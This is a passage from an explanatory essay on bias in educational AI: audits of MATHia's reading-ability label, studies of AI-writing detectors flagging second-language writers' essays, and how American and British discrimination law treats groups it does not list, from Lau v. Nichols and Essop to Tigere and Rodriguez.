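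MATHia doesn't let a student offset a weak skill with a strong one. It keeps her on a topic until it estimates that she has mastered every skill in it, or until she reaches a maximum number of problems. If the wording of the problems holds her back, doing well on equations elsewhere won't get her through the topic any faster.

### Why reweighting changed almost nothing

Like Dang and colleagues, Stinar and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by reweighting the training data so that group membership and correct answers were no longer correlated. With the first year's figures, a correct answer from an emerging reader would have a weight of about 1.10 and a wrong answer about 0.78. For other students, the weights would be about 0.97 and 1.09.

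The overall impact ratio fell from 0.885 to 0.883 in the first year and did not change in the second. The ratio for the skill "apply exponent" stayed at 0.609. Stinar and colleagues think the method failed because it corrects the dataset as a whole and so misses biases within individual skills.

The simpler reason is probably that a knowledge-tracing model has one set of parameters per skill for all students and no data on how well each student reads. The weights also leave the overall share of correct answers unchanged. A model fitted to the reweighted data will therefore be nearly the same as the original.

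### Changing the model or the wording

None of these comparisons can show whether a student got a question wrong because of her mathematics or her reading. If she knows the skill but misreads the problem, a model can correctly predict that she will get it wrong and still underestimate her mathematics. Stinar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding reading as a separate skill on the steps that require it, so that the software could attribute some wrong answers to reading.

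Carnegie Learning has tested another remedy, rewriting the problems. For *Rewriting Math Word Problems to Improve Learning Outcomes for Emerging Readers* (Almoubayyed, Bastoni and colleagues, 2023), staff rewrote 200 word problems from two topics, using clearer language and more familiar situations but keeping the mathematics the same. The software then randomly gave students either the old or the new versions, and the analysis covered 12,374 students.

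Emerging readers made 8% fewer errors per problem with the new wording. The share who reached the maximum number of problems without mastering the topic fell by 13% in one topic and 21% in the other. The paper's text gives these figures as increases in the share who mastered all the skills, but its chart shows decreases in the share who failed, which is a smaller effect. Other students' errors also fell by 8%, but in one topic the share who failed to master it rose by 26%.

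The trial assigned the wording at random, so it is better evidence than the audit that wording causes some of the errors. It also shows that the company could use the emerging-reader label to give the new versions only to the students they seem to help.

### A group that is always a quarter of the students

If weak readers are defined as the lowest quarter, the group will contain about 25% of students in any school, however well they read. In Almoubayyed and colleagues' data, 78% of students in a Midwestern district passed the state English test, compared with 49% in a Southeastern one. Even with perfect predictions, the lowest quarter in the Midwestern district would include some students who passed. In the Southeastern district, it would leave out about half of those who failed and count them as "other readers". The audit would then compare weak readers with a group in which about one-third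 were also weak readers, at least by that state's test.

The size of the group also can't show progress. If every student in a district learned to read better, a quarter of them would still be emerging readers. But defining the group as a quarter of students gives the auditor enough students to compare, whereas small ethnic groups often have too few.

The label also groups together students with different needs. Stinar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate students who are learning English from students who struggle to read in any language. A translation might help a student who has recently arrived from Brazil but do nothing for a dyslexic student who grew up speaking English. The law may also treat these two students differently, since dyslexia can count as a disability.

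### How the estimator's errors affect the audit

The estimator places some strong readers in the emerging group and leaves some weak readers out, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose 250 of 1,000 students are weak readers who answer 60% of questions correctly, and the rest answer 80% correctly. If the estimator's scores follow a bell curve both for weak readers and for the rest, an estimator with an AUC of 0.80 would put about 140 of the weak readers in its lowest quarter, along with 110 stronger ones. This emerging group would then average 69% and the others 77%, so a true gap of 20 points would look like 8. These averages are close to those in the MATHia audit, though nobody knows how large the true gap is there.

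Other errors could exaggerate the gap. The estimator counts hints and wrong first answers in the introductory lesson, and the audit measures whether students answer correctly on the first attempt without a hint. A student who reads well but habitually clicks for hints could look like a weak reader and also do badly on the audit's measure.

In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues studied 3,361 students and found that those with lower predicted reading ability more often guessed rapidly or leaned on hints (a correlation of −0.35). These students may do this because they can't follow the text, but the reading estimator may also be detecting the guessing and hint use. However, earlier work by Almoubayyed's team found that performance in MATHia's introductory lesson tracks English scores, relative to mathematics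 scores, more closely than almost anything else in MATHia does.

The estimator's accuracy can also differ by race and sex. When Almoubayyed and colleagues trained it on the Southeastern district and tested it on the Midwestern one, it did worse for non-white students and for boys. The version trained on the Midwestern district did not have this problem. Khanna and colleagues later wrote that the developers had ensured that performance did not vary by ethnicity and gender, but this is true only of some versions. An auditor who uses estimated reading ability to define groups beyond race and sex could therefore introduce errors related to race and sex into the audit.

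Stinar and colleagues accept a rough label mainly because they would often have no label otherwise. Developers whose software serves hundreds of thousands of students rarely have those students' test scores or demographic records, but they do have complete data from the introductory lesson for every student. The researchers also argue that an early estimate lets a school offer help while it can still make a difference.

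This is a good argument for using the label to offer help, because a student who gets clearer wording by mistake usually loses little. It is a weaker argument for using the label in an audit, which has to identify which students the software is failing. A school district has better information than the company, and could use its own reading scores and records of English learners instead.

### Asking students who they are

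Belitz instead proposes building groups from students' descriptions of themselves. The method uses the Twenty Statements Test, the 1954 "Who am I?" survey that Nasiar and colleagues gave to middle-school pupils.

Researchers sort the answers into categories, starting from a scheme published in 1968 and adding categories for answers that don't fit. The categories are nested, so an auditor can merge groups that are too small. Athletic and technological activities, for example, both belong to "Interests and Activities". A student can be in several groups, such as American and Cape Verdean. The researchers then interview students about their answers, combine these categories with established ones such as race and gender, and compare the software's accuracy across all of them.

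This could reveal groups that schools don't record. Belitz gives the example of students who don't see themselves as a "math person", which can affect how they learn. It could also help explain a gap between familiar groups. If a tutoring program fails students who seldom ask for help, and girls at one school have learned not to ask, an audit by gender will find a gap. But gender would not be the cause, and a remedy aimed at girls would miss the boys who don't ask either.

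The group's later results are interesting but limited. For *Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data*, Belitz, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the test to 118 MATHia users in a small northeastern city. About 55% mentioned their gender, 38% their race or ethnicity, 67% being a student, and just over half their intellectual interests or abilities. The researchers combined the last two categories as "learning identity".

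Students who mentioned a learning identity tended to complete more lessons (a correlation of 0.23). Mentioning gender or race had no detectable correlation with lessons completed. The analysis compared students who mentioned their gender with students who didn't, so it doesn't show whether girls and boys progressed equally. Belitz and colleagues write of the "positive impact of learning identity on outcomes", but students who are already doing well may be more likely to call themselves good at mathematics. The analysis wasn't an audit either, because the number of lessons a student completes doesn't show whether the software made a mistake about her.

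Nasiar and colleagues ran an audit and found more differences by learning identity than by gender or race. Their boredom detector had an AUC of 0.56 for pupils who described themselves as good students or good at mathematics, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for the other groups. Some scores are based on very little data. The frustration detector had an AUC of 0.94 for pupils who described themselves negatively as learners, but this was one of the smallest groups, and observers recorded frustration only 42 times among all the pupils they watched.

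The method also takes a lot of work. Pupils have to write answers, researchers have to read and classify them, and such studies need consent from both parents and pupils. Nasiar and colleagues surveyed 219 pupils but could use only 95, because the rest had no matching classroom observations.

Another problem is that students mention only what is on their minds. In Belitz and colleagues' study, 43 of the 70 students whom the school recorded as African-American mentioned no race or ethnicity. An auditor who relied on the survey alone would have left most of these students out of any comparison by race, which is a strong reason to combine the survey with school records.

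The survey would probably be a poor way to find weak readers. Few teenagers are likely to write on a form at school that they are bad at reading. Belitz and colleagues offered the survey in the four languages students most often spoke at home, which helps students still learning English. But a student who struggles to read in any language would still have to read the instructions and type up to twenty answers.

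## AI-writing detectors and students writing in a second language

Some of MATHia's weak readers are still learning English. Second-language writers have also been the main worry about AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay. A false positive occurs when a detector attributes a student's own essay to AI, which can lead to a charge of cheating.

Neither American nor British law lists language as a protected attribute in education, but both protect national origin, which is often correlated with language. Studies disagree about whether detectors are biased, partly because they use "non-native" for different groups of people.

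### How a detector scores an essay

Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model reads the essay and calculates, for each word, the probability that this word would follow the ones before it. With n words and probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the formula is

Perplexity = exp(−(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / n)

If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots mostly produce likely words, so their text has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text below a cut-off. A student with a small English vocabulary also uses common words in common patterns, so her honest essay may fall below the cut-off too. Her mistakes, such as misspelt words, raise the perplexity because the model gives them a low probability.

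Other detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of human and AI writing, and perhaps nobody knows which patterns they use. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that, unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't provide evidence for its result. An accused student therefore has little to rebut.

### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, whom they presumed to be native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

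The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The first result is good evidence that word choice affected these detectors, because they flagged fewer essays even though a chatbot had now edited them. The second is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so the detectors could have been right to flag them.

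The two groups differed in age, country and purpose for writing, as well as in first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian, criticises research in this field for comparing error rates only by attributes of the writer, when the conditions in which people write can also affect the result. 91 essays from one Chinese forum also can't show how the detectors would classify writing by Spanish or Arabic speakers.

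### Later tests with other groups

In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison, because their native and non-native writers had all taken the same test, the GRE, which is used for admission to graduate school. The researchers work for ETS, the company that runs the GRE, and they built their own detectors for GRE essays. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native writers. The study shows that a fair detector is possible, but it doesn't show that the detectors teachers find online are fair.

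In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) retested Liang and colleagues' essays with a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That false-positive rate is much lower than the earlier 61.2%, but still high. The TOEFL essays had lower perplexity, typically about 12 compared with 20 for the American essays. However, Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so predictable wording doesn't seem to explain its mistakes.

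In Czech, the gap nearly disappeared. Plagramme flagged two of 100 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years, and one of 100 by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' essays were also less predictable than the children's, probably because Czech grammar gives learners more opportunities to make mistakes.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on American pupils. It covered 16 detectors and 41,743 essays from grades 6 to 12, 10,664 of them by pupils labelled as English learners. After adjusting for perplexity, essay length, race, sex and family income, ten detectors were more likely to flag the learners and two were more likely to flag the other pupils. Learner status explained a meaningful share of the errors for only four of those ten, and two of the four were worse than guessing at telling human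 essays from AI ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, gave the two groups almost identical average scores.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for Desklib on some of the same essays, with a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other pupils. The paper is unclear about whether recall here means the share of human essays that the program recognised as human. If it does, Desklib falsely flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of the others. Basu, Zhang and Raheja work for the company that makes the writing assistant Grammarly.

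In Stowe and colleagues' data, most of the detectors were more likely to flag better-off students, so an audit by family income would have missed the problem. Among second-language learners, non-white students were much more likely to be flagged than white students.

Graduate applicants gave a different result again. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used the commercial detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They found no difference in false positives for international applicants, or for applicants who had taken an English test because their undergraduate degree was not taught in English. (GPTZero gave them free access to its software.)

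By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If not being flagged is the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 30.7 divided by 61.4, or 0.5. The earlier essays suggest that the gap exists because international applicants used AI more, though an auditor who had only the 2025 figures might conclude that the detector was badly biased. To measure false positives, an auditor needs essays known to have been written without AI.

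| Study | Second-language writers | Comparison group | Result for honest essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum | American eighth-graders | 61.2% and 5.2% flagged |
| Al Ali and colleagues, English | The same essays | The same essays | 23.1% and 0% flagged |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech | Learners with two years' study | Czech schoolchildren | 2% and 1% flagged |
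| Jiang and colleagues | Non-native GRE takers | Native GRE takers | No evidence of bias |
| Stowe and colleagues | Pupils labelled as English learners | Other American pupils | 10 of 16 detectors worse for learners |
| Isley and colleagues | International applicants or English-test takers | Other applicants to the same programme | No difference found |

### Proficiency, length and the choice of detector

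Some of this disagreement comes from how the groups are defined. American schools stop labelling pupils as English learners once they are proficient, so the label selects students whose English is still limited. A graduate applicant from Beijing, by contrast, may write better English than many native speakers. Schools in England record a pupil's first language even if she is fluent in English, so an audit that used their records would mix pupils who arrived last month with pupils who have spoken English since nursery.

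In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) sorted 2,569 writers, nearly all Asian learners of English, separately by proficiency and by whether English was a foreign language, a second language or their native one. Both factors affected accuracy for nearly every detector. But about 92% of the texts they tested were AI imitations of such writers, so their accuracy figures mostly reflect how often detectors missed AI writing and are weak evidence about false accusations.

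Text length also matters. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported a significant gap in false positive rates between native and second-language writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Its competitor Pangram reports that on longer texts Turnitin's rates were 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native writers, while Pangram's own rates on the same texts were 0.02% and zero. These are companies' figures about their own products or a rival's, but they fit the idea that short exercises by beginners are most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

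The choice of detector probably matters more than any of this. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company, where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, and the highest rates may have little to do with language. GLTR, for example, flagged 99.9% of these manuscripts, but according to figures that Li and Wan reproduce, it also flags 99.3% of ordinary human text at one common cut-off and 0.05% at a stricter one.

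Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The increase suggests that detectors do not simply penalise non-native English. A university that switched detectors could therefore change which students were at risk of being wrongly flagged, and whether paying for an editor protected them.

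*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) also reports trade-offs that most disadvantage non-native authors. Pratama tested both abstracts written by AI and abstracts polished by it. It isn't obvious what counts as a false positive for polished text, because universities may differ on whether a student who writes her own essay can ask a chatbot to correct the grammar.

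### American law on language

Stowe and colleagues call English learners "disadvantaged" rather than "protected" because only two of the four attributes they studied, gender and race or ethnicity, are protected in the United States. Language is not on the federal lists of protected attributes for education, but the law protects English learners in other ways.

The main precedent is *Lau v. Nichols*, about Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco. The Supreme Court held that there was "no equality of treatment merely by providing students with the same facilities" when they couldn't understand the teaching. It relied on Title VI and on regulations that banned discriminatory effects. Both legal grounds have since weakened, because *Sandoval* limited Title VI itself to intentional discrimination and the Education Department has repealed its effects regulations.

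*Lau*'s remaining force depends largely on the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, which Congress passed seven months after the ruling. A pupil could argue that a detector creates a language barrier if it repeatedly mistakes learners' English for a chatbot's, and that the school must take "appropriate action" to overcome it. The argument is plausible because the clause requires no proof of intent, but courts developed their test for language teaching, and it is hard to apply to a disciplinary tool.

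A university student can't use that Act and would have to rely on national origin under Title VI. Courts don't equate language with national origin. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), an employment case, an appeals court ruled against a bilingual salesman fired for speaking Spanish at work, reasoning that he could have chosen to speak English. The judges suggested that language might be more like skin colour for somebody who speaks only one. A student can't choose to write like a native speaker, so her position is closer to that of the person with only one language, but she would still have to show that the university intended to discriminate by national origin.

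### The rescinded federal guidance

For a short time, federal guidance addressed this exact problem. In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In its first example, a high school teacher runs book reports through a free AI detector, unaware that it has a low error rate for native English speakers and a high one for everyone else. The detector flags the only two English learners in the class, neither of whom used AI, and the teacher fails them both and reports them for dishonesty. When a parent appeals, the principal says she believes the detector.

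OCR wrote that it would likely have reason to investigate such a complaint, because the pupils might not be able to participate "equally and meaningfully" in the school's teaching. This reasoning comes from the *Lau* line of cases and doesn't depend on the teacher's intent. Having reason to investigate is only the standard for opening a case, not a finding that the school broke the law.

The department has since rescinded the document and keeps it online only as a historical record. The guidance never had the force of law, so withdrawing it did not change Title VI. But a parent can no longer show the principal a current federal document that describes her child's situation, and a district has less reason to expect OCR to take up her complaint.

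### Disputes over detectors

In the clearest court decision against a university's use of a detector, a New York court in January 2026 overturned Adelphi University's finding that a student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write a paper. The decision did not concern language. *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a brief item by the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the court found Adelphi had not given him a proper appeal and had relied too heavily on Turnitin's result. Other detectors had put the probability of AI use at zero.

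Newby won on arguments open to any student, whatever their first language. A student making them doesn't have to find other second-language writers, compare error rates or prove a motive. But a ruling about one student's appeal doesn't require the university to check whether its detector makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

### First language in British law

The Equality Act protects national origin as part of race. A lecturer who checks only the essays of students with foreign names is probably committing direct race discrimination. If the university checks everybody's essays and the detector makes more mistakes about second-language writers, a student would have to claim indirect discrimination under section 19. The student would also have to define the disadvantaged group by national origin instead of language.

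Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, 200 of them by students of Chinese national origin. It flags ten of the Chinese students' essays (5%) and eight of the other 800 (1%), so the Chinese students are five times as likely to face a false accusation. Yet the impact ratio, which compares the shares of each group not flagged (95% and 99%), is 0.96, and an auditor who accepted anything above 0.8 would pass the detector. When the harm is rare but serious, the auditor should compare the false positive rates directly, and a court could do the same.

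Some of the 200 students may have grown up in Manchester speaking English. If the detector treats them like other native speakers, the gap by national origin will be smaller than the gap by language. The university may not be able to identify these students from its records, because nationality doesn't show which language a student learned first.

The university would then have to justify its practice. Preventing cheating is a legitimate aim, but staff could ask to see the student's drafts or talk to her about the essay before imposing a penalty. If these steps would catch cheats about as well, the university would struggle to defend a rule that treats the detector's score as proof.

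National origin doesn't cover every second-language writer. A deaf student whose first language is British Sign Language may have British parents and have lived in Britain all her life. If a detector mistakes her written English for a chatbot's, she would do better to claim disability discrimination than national origin discrimination, even though the software may have made the same error with her as with a student from Shanghai.

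## What the law offers a group that is not listed

The antidiscrimination statutes that cover American and British schools give a student no claim just because she lives in a rural area, learns slowly or reads badly. She may still have a claim if her group overlaps with a listed group, or if her difficulty amounts to a disability. If neither applies, she can try a human rights or constitutional guarantee that has no fixed list of protected groups.

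### A test with unequal pass rates

*Essop v Home Office*, the 2017 case on unexplained disadvantage, is the most useful British precedent for a claim based on overlap. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before they could seek certain promotions. The judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*, records that the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and that the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates. The probability of each gap arising by chance was about one in a thousand, and nobody could explain either gap.

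The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove both why their group did worse and that they themselves had failed for the same reason. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale pointed out that there is no accepted explanation for women's lower average grades in chess, yet an employer who demanded a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage. The claimants only had to show that the test had caused their group's disadvantage and their own. The Home Office could still answer that a particular candidate had failed because he didn't prepare, or that the test was justified. The Court sent the case back to a tribunal without deciding whether the test was lawful.

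A weak reader could therefore sue without proving how poor reading confuses the software, but she would need a gap between groups that the law lists. Suppose a program wrongly holds back 30% of weak readers and 10% of other pupils, whatever their ethnicity. A school has 100 pupils of Bangladeshi origin, 40 of them weak readers, and 900 others, of whom 180 are weak readers. The program wrongly holds back 18 of the 100 Bangladeshi pupils (18%) and 126 of the 900 others (14%), so a gap of 20 points by reading level becomes a gap of 4 points by ethnicity. If errors depend only on membership of the unlisted group, the rule is

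Gap between listed groups = gap between unlisted groups × difference in overlap

The overlap, meaning the share of each listed group that belongs to the unlisted one, is 40% for one group and 20% for the other, so the gap is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. In a school of this size, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so a court might well find the gap unconvincing.

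If the claim succeeded, it might also help pupils outside the listed group. Under section 19A of the Equality Act, a white British pupil who reads poorly could argue that he suffered substantively the same disadvantage as the Bangladeshi pupils. A rural student in England would probably have to claim instead that the software disadvantages white British students, because few people from ethnic minorities live in the countryside.

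### IQ tests in California

*Larry P. v. Riles* is the best-known American case of this kind in education. Six Black schoolchildren in San Francisco sued in 1971 over IQ tests that California used to place children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", then the official term. These classes did not prepare children to return to ordinary lessons. According to Judge Poole's opinion for the appeals court, Black children were about 9% of the state's pupils in 1968–69 but 27% of those in these classes. About 2% of all children scored below the cut-off, compared with about 15% of Black children.

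The children won at trial in *Larry P. v. Riles* (Northern District of California, 1979). The judge held that the tests were culturally biased and that the state had not validated them for this purpose. California could not show that Black children who scored below 70 had an intellectual disability. The test makers had changed questions so that boys and girls would get the same spread of scores, but had never tried this for race.

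The appeals court upheld the result in 1984 under Title VI and two disability statutes. It reversed the constitutional part of the ruling because the evidence didn't show that the state superintendent, the only defendant who appealed, had meant to discriminate.

Little remains of the Title VI part. It relied on the tests' discriminatory effect. Pupils have been unable to sue over such effects since *Sandoval*, and federal regulations no longer cover them. More of the disability part survives. Federal special education law still requires schools to choose assessments that don't discriminate "on a racial or cultural basis", to use them only for purposes for which they are valid, and not to rely on any single one. Parents could use these rules if a district used a tutoring program's estimates to decide that a child belonged in special education. The rules wouldn't help a child whom the program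 merely kept on fractions for too long.

The remedy in *Larry P.* was meant to protect Black children, but it also denied some of them an assessment that a white classmate could have. In 1986 the trial judge extended his ban to IQ tests for Black children referred for any special education class. Other Black parents wanted their children to have the tests and challenged the extension, which the judge lifted in 1992 (Education Week). An appeals court agreed in 1994, but the state education department announced the next day that it would keep its own ban (Education Week). The California Department of Education has since told schools that they don't need to use an IQ test to identify a learning disability in any child.

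### When slow learning or weak reading is a disability

Disability law in both the US and the UK requires an impairment, so low attainment alone is not enough. A student who reads badly because of dyslexia may be legally disabled, but one who reads equally badly because she missed two years of school usually isn't.

The definition of a "specific learning disability" in American special education law excludes problems that result mainly from "environmental, cultural, or economic disadvantage", and a school may not classify a child as disabled if the main reason for her difficulty is poor teaching or limited English. Section 504 and the ADA define disability more broadly. A student with dyslexia can qualify even if her marks are good, because federal rules take account of the extra time and effort she needs to read.

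In *Paterson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2007), a British appeal tribunal reached a similar result for a senior police officer with dyslexia, who needed 25% more time in promotion exams. The first tribunal had compared him with the general population and found the effect minor. The appeal tribunal held that his performance should be compared with how he would perform without dyslexia. A slow learner with no identifiable impairment can't make that comparison.

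In England she may have "special educational needs" instead. The Children and Families Act 2014 covers a child who has significantly greater difficulty in learning than most children of her age and needs special provision, whether or not she is disabled. Speaking another language at home doesn't count by itself. Her state school must then use its "best endeavours" to give her the help she needs. This is a right to support, not protection against discrimination, but it could give her parents a reason to object if a tutoring program kept moving her on too early.

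### "Other status" and student loans

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in how people enjoy their other Convention rights, including the right to education. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities, such as councils and state schools, to comply with it. Article 14 lists sex, race, language, religion, property and several other grounds, and ends with "or other status". A student whose work an AI-writing detector wrongly flags could therefore claim discrimination based on language, without having to recast her complaint as one about national origin.

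Judges have interpreted "other status" generously, to include homelessness, past work for the KGB and serving a long prison sentence. In the homelessness case, *R (RJM) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), Lord Walker compared personal characteristics to a series of concentric circles. Innate traits such as sex are at the centre, and the further out a characteristic lies, the easier it is for the government to justify treating people differently because of it.

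Beaurish Tigere came to England from Zambia at age six and later won a university place. The government refused her a student loan because she had only temporary permission to stay. It conceded that immigration status was an "other status", so the case depended on whether the rule was justified.

Hale (2015), in *R (on the application of Tigere)*, asked whether the aim was important enough to limit a fundamental right, whether the rule was rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive rule could have achieved it, and whether the overall balance was fair. The government wanted to lend to students who would stay and contribute to the economy. Hale accepted this aim, but Tigere was almost certain to stay. The government could have written a rule that fitted its aim better, for example by including young adults who had spent at least half their lives in Britain.

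In 2011 the government assessed how its funding policy affected people with temporary permission like Tigere's. But it considered only the characteristics listed in the Equality Act, not these students' right to education, so the assessment did not address the harm that Tigere later complained of.

The claimant in the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Tigere)* (2015) won by three votes to two. According to the case summary, the dissenting judges preferred a clear rule that officials could apply quickly and consistently. The majority also upheld a separate requirement of three years' lawful residence.

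The case closest to the situation of slow learners is the High Court's *ALR and others v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2025), about the government's decision to charge value added tax on private school fees. Some claimants were pupils with special educational needs but no education, health and care plan, the document that legally entitles a child to specific help. The government again conceded that having such needs without a plan was a status.

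The pupils complained that the tax treated them like everybody else. Under *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000), a state can discriminate by failing to treat people differently when their situations are significantly different. The High Court accepted that these pupils were in a different situation, because if they had to leave their schools, a state school might not meet their needs. They lost because the court found the treatment justified. The government estimated that exempting them would cost £450 million in a year, and argued that it would be unfair to the 1.1 million state school pupils with similar needs. Parliament had also considered the exemption.

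Two religious groups appealed on their own claims and lost. In *BYL and others v. The Chancellor of the Exchequer and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal applied the four questions Hale had asked. It found compelling reasons not to exempt low-fee schools, including the unfairness to schools with fees just above any threshold.

The *Thlimmenos* argument fits tutoring software fairly well, because using a single model for slow and fast learners treats different students alike. A school that bought the software without considering slow learners would also deserve less deference than Parliament, because Hale gave more weight to a decision when the government had considered the issue. But the pupil would first have to persuade a court that a weak tutoring program affects her right to education closely enough for Article 14 to apply. She could not use the article against a vendor or, in most cases,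 a private school.

A rural student would have to argue that living in the countryside is a status. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010) that a person's country of residence can be one, which supports her argument but doesn't settle it. Defining the group as "students whom the model misses" would be riskier, because British judges have doubted that a status can consist entirely of the treatment someone complains about, although the European court has been less strict on this point.

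### Poorer districts and the American Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment does not list protected groups. It forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws", and it binds public schools but not private ones. The Supreme Court has in effect added a list by reviewing some kinds of rule more strictly than others. A rule that classifies people by race needs a compelling justification, and a rule that classifies them by sex needs a very persuasive one. Most other rules need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

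In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), families in Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican American district, challenged the way Texas paid for schools. Edgewood taxed property at a higher rate than its rich neighbour Alamo Heights but had $356 to spend per pupil, compared with $594 in Alamo Heights. The Court ruled 5–4 against the families. The majority doubted that people in poor districts formed a definable disadvantaged class, and held that education is not a fundamental right under the federal Constitution. Texas therefore needed only a rational reason for its funding system, and the Court accepted local control of schools as one. A court would apply the same weak review to a rural student's complaint about her school's software.

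Nine years later, in *Plyler v. Doe*, the Court struck down a Texas law that let schools shut out children who were in the country illegally. It again said that education was not a fundamental right, and it didn't give these children the special protection it gives racial groups. But it required Texas to show a substantial interest, because the law would penalise children for life for something their parents had done. Hale gave similar reasons in *Tigere*.

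*Plyler* involved children who would have had no public schooling, and the Court has been reluctant to extend it. In *Kadrmas v. Dickinson Public Schools* (1988), the family of Sarita Kadrmas, a rural pupil in North Dakota, objected to a school bus fee of $97 a year. The family was close to the poverty line and lived about 16 miles from her school. The Court applied the weakest review and upheld the fee by five votes to four. If a charge for getting to school didn't call for stricter review, a tutoring program that works less well for rural pupils almost certainly won't.

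State constitutions have been more useful to rural schools. In *Tennessee Small School Systems v. McWherter* (1993), small rural districts persuaded Tennessee's highest court that the state's school funding system violated the state constitution. The case concerned statewide funding, and a constitutional claim based on one program's error rate would be much harder to make.

### Wachter's case for protecting algorithmic groups

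Companies use algorithms to sort people into groups such as dog owners or sad teenagers, or by unnamed patterns in their clicks. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that lawmakers should extend protection to these groups, even if they don't match or correlate with a listed one.

A common reason for protecting race or sex is that people can't change them, or shouldn't have to. Wachter's theory of "artificial immutability" is that people can be equally stuck in an algorithmic group. They may not know that it exists or understand what put them in it, and its boundaries can shift before they can respond. Tschiatschek and colleagues' adaptive tutor fits this description, because a student may never find out whether it currently counts her as a slow or a fast learner.

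One objection to protecting unlisted groups is that almost any rule disadvantages somebody. In the school fees case, the High Court quoted Lord Reed's warning that "almost any legislation is capable of challenge under article 14", and a machine-learning model draws far more distinctions than a statute. Another objection is that the listed groups have faced exclusion from jobs, housing and schools over generations, while a student misjudged by one mathematics program may do well everywhere else. If courts had to hear her claim, they might take discrimination claims in general less seriously.

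A general legal duty to make software accurate would probably not have brought to light the problem with the model in the 1,000-student college course unless someone had compared the groups. The model was right about 86% of students overall but missed three in five of the rural students who failed. A critic could argue for such a duty on the grounds that the real wrong is inaccuracy, and its appeal is that nobody would have to define a group.

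The first objection seems the strongest. Wachter explains well why students can't protect themselves from a hidden category, but being stuck in a category isn't always harmful. A program that gives slow learners more practice puts them in a group they can't see or leave, and most of them are better off for it.

### Closed, open and mixed lists

Because the Equality Act's list is closed, a school knows in advance which groups it must think about. Parliament decides what goes on the list, and judges don't have to rank one kind of unfairness against another. But a new group has to wait for legislation, however badly a program treats it.

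With an open list such as Article 14's, the argument shifts from who is protected to what treatment is justified. This is fairer to unusual claimants like Tigere, but makes the outcome hard to predict. It also raises the question "Why stop there?", which the High Court asked about exemptions from the school fees tax.

South Africa's equality legislation of 2000 mixes the two. If a claimant makes out a basic case of discrimination on a listed ground such as race, the law presumes that it was unfair unless the defendant proves otherwise. A claimant who relies on an unlisted ground must first show that the treatment entrenches systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity or seriously harms her equal enjoyment of her rights. The defendant then has to prove that the discrimination was fair.

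A mixed list probably suits educational software best. Schools would know which comparisons they must always make, and rural students could go to court if they could show serious harm. Small gaps like those in Dang and colleagues' audit would probably not qualify. But a student needs evidence before she can start a case, and the school or vendor usually has it.

### Separate models for separate groups

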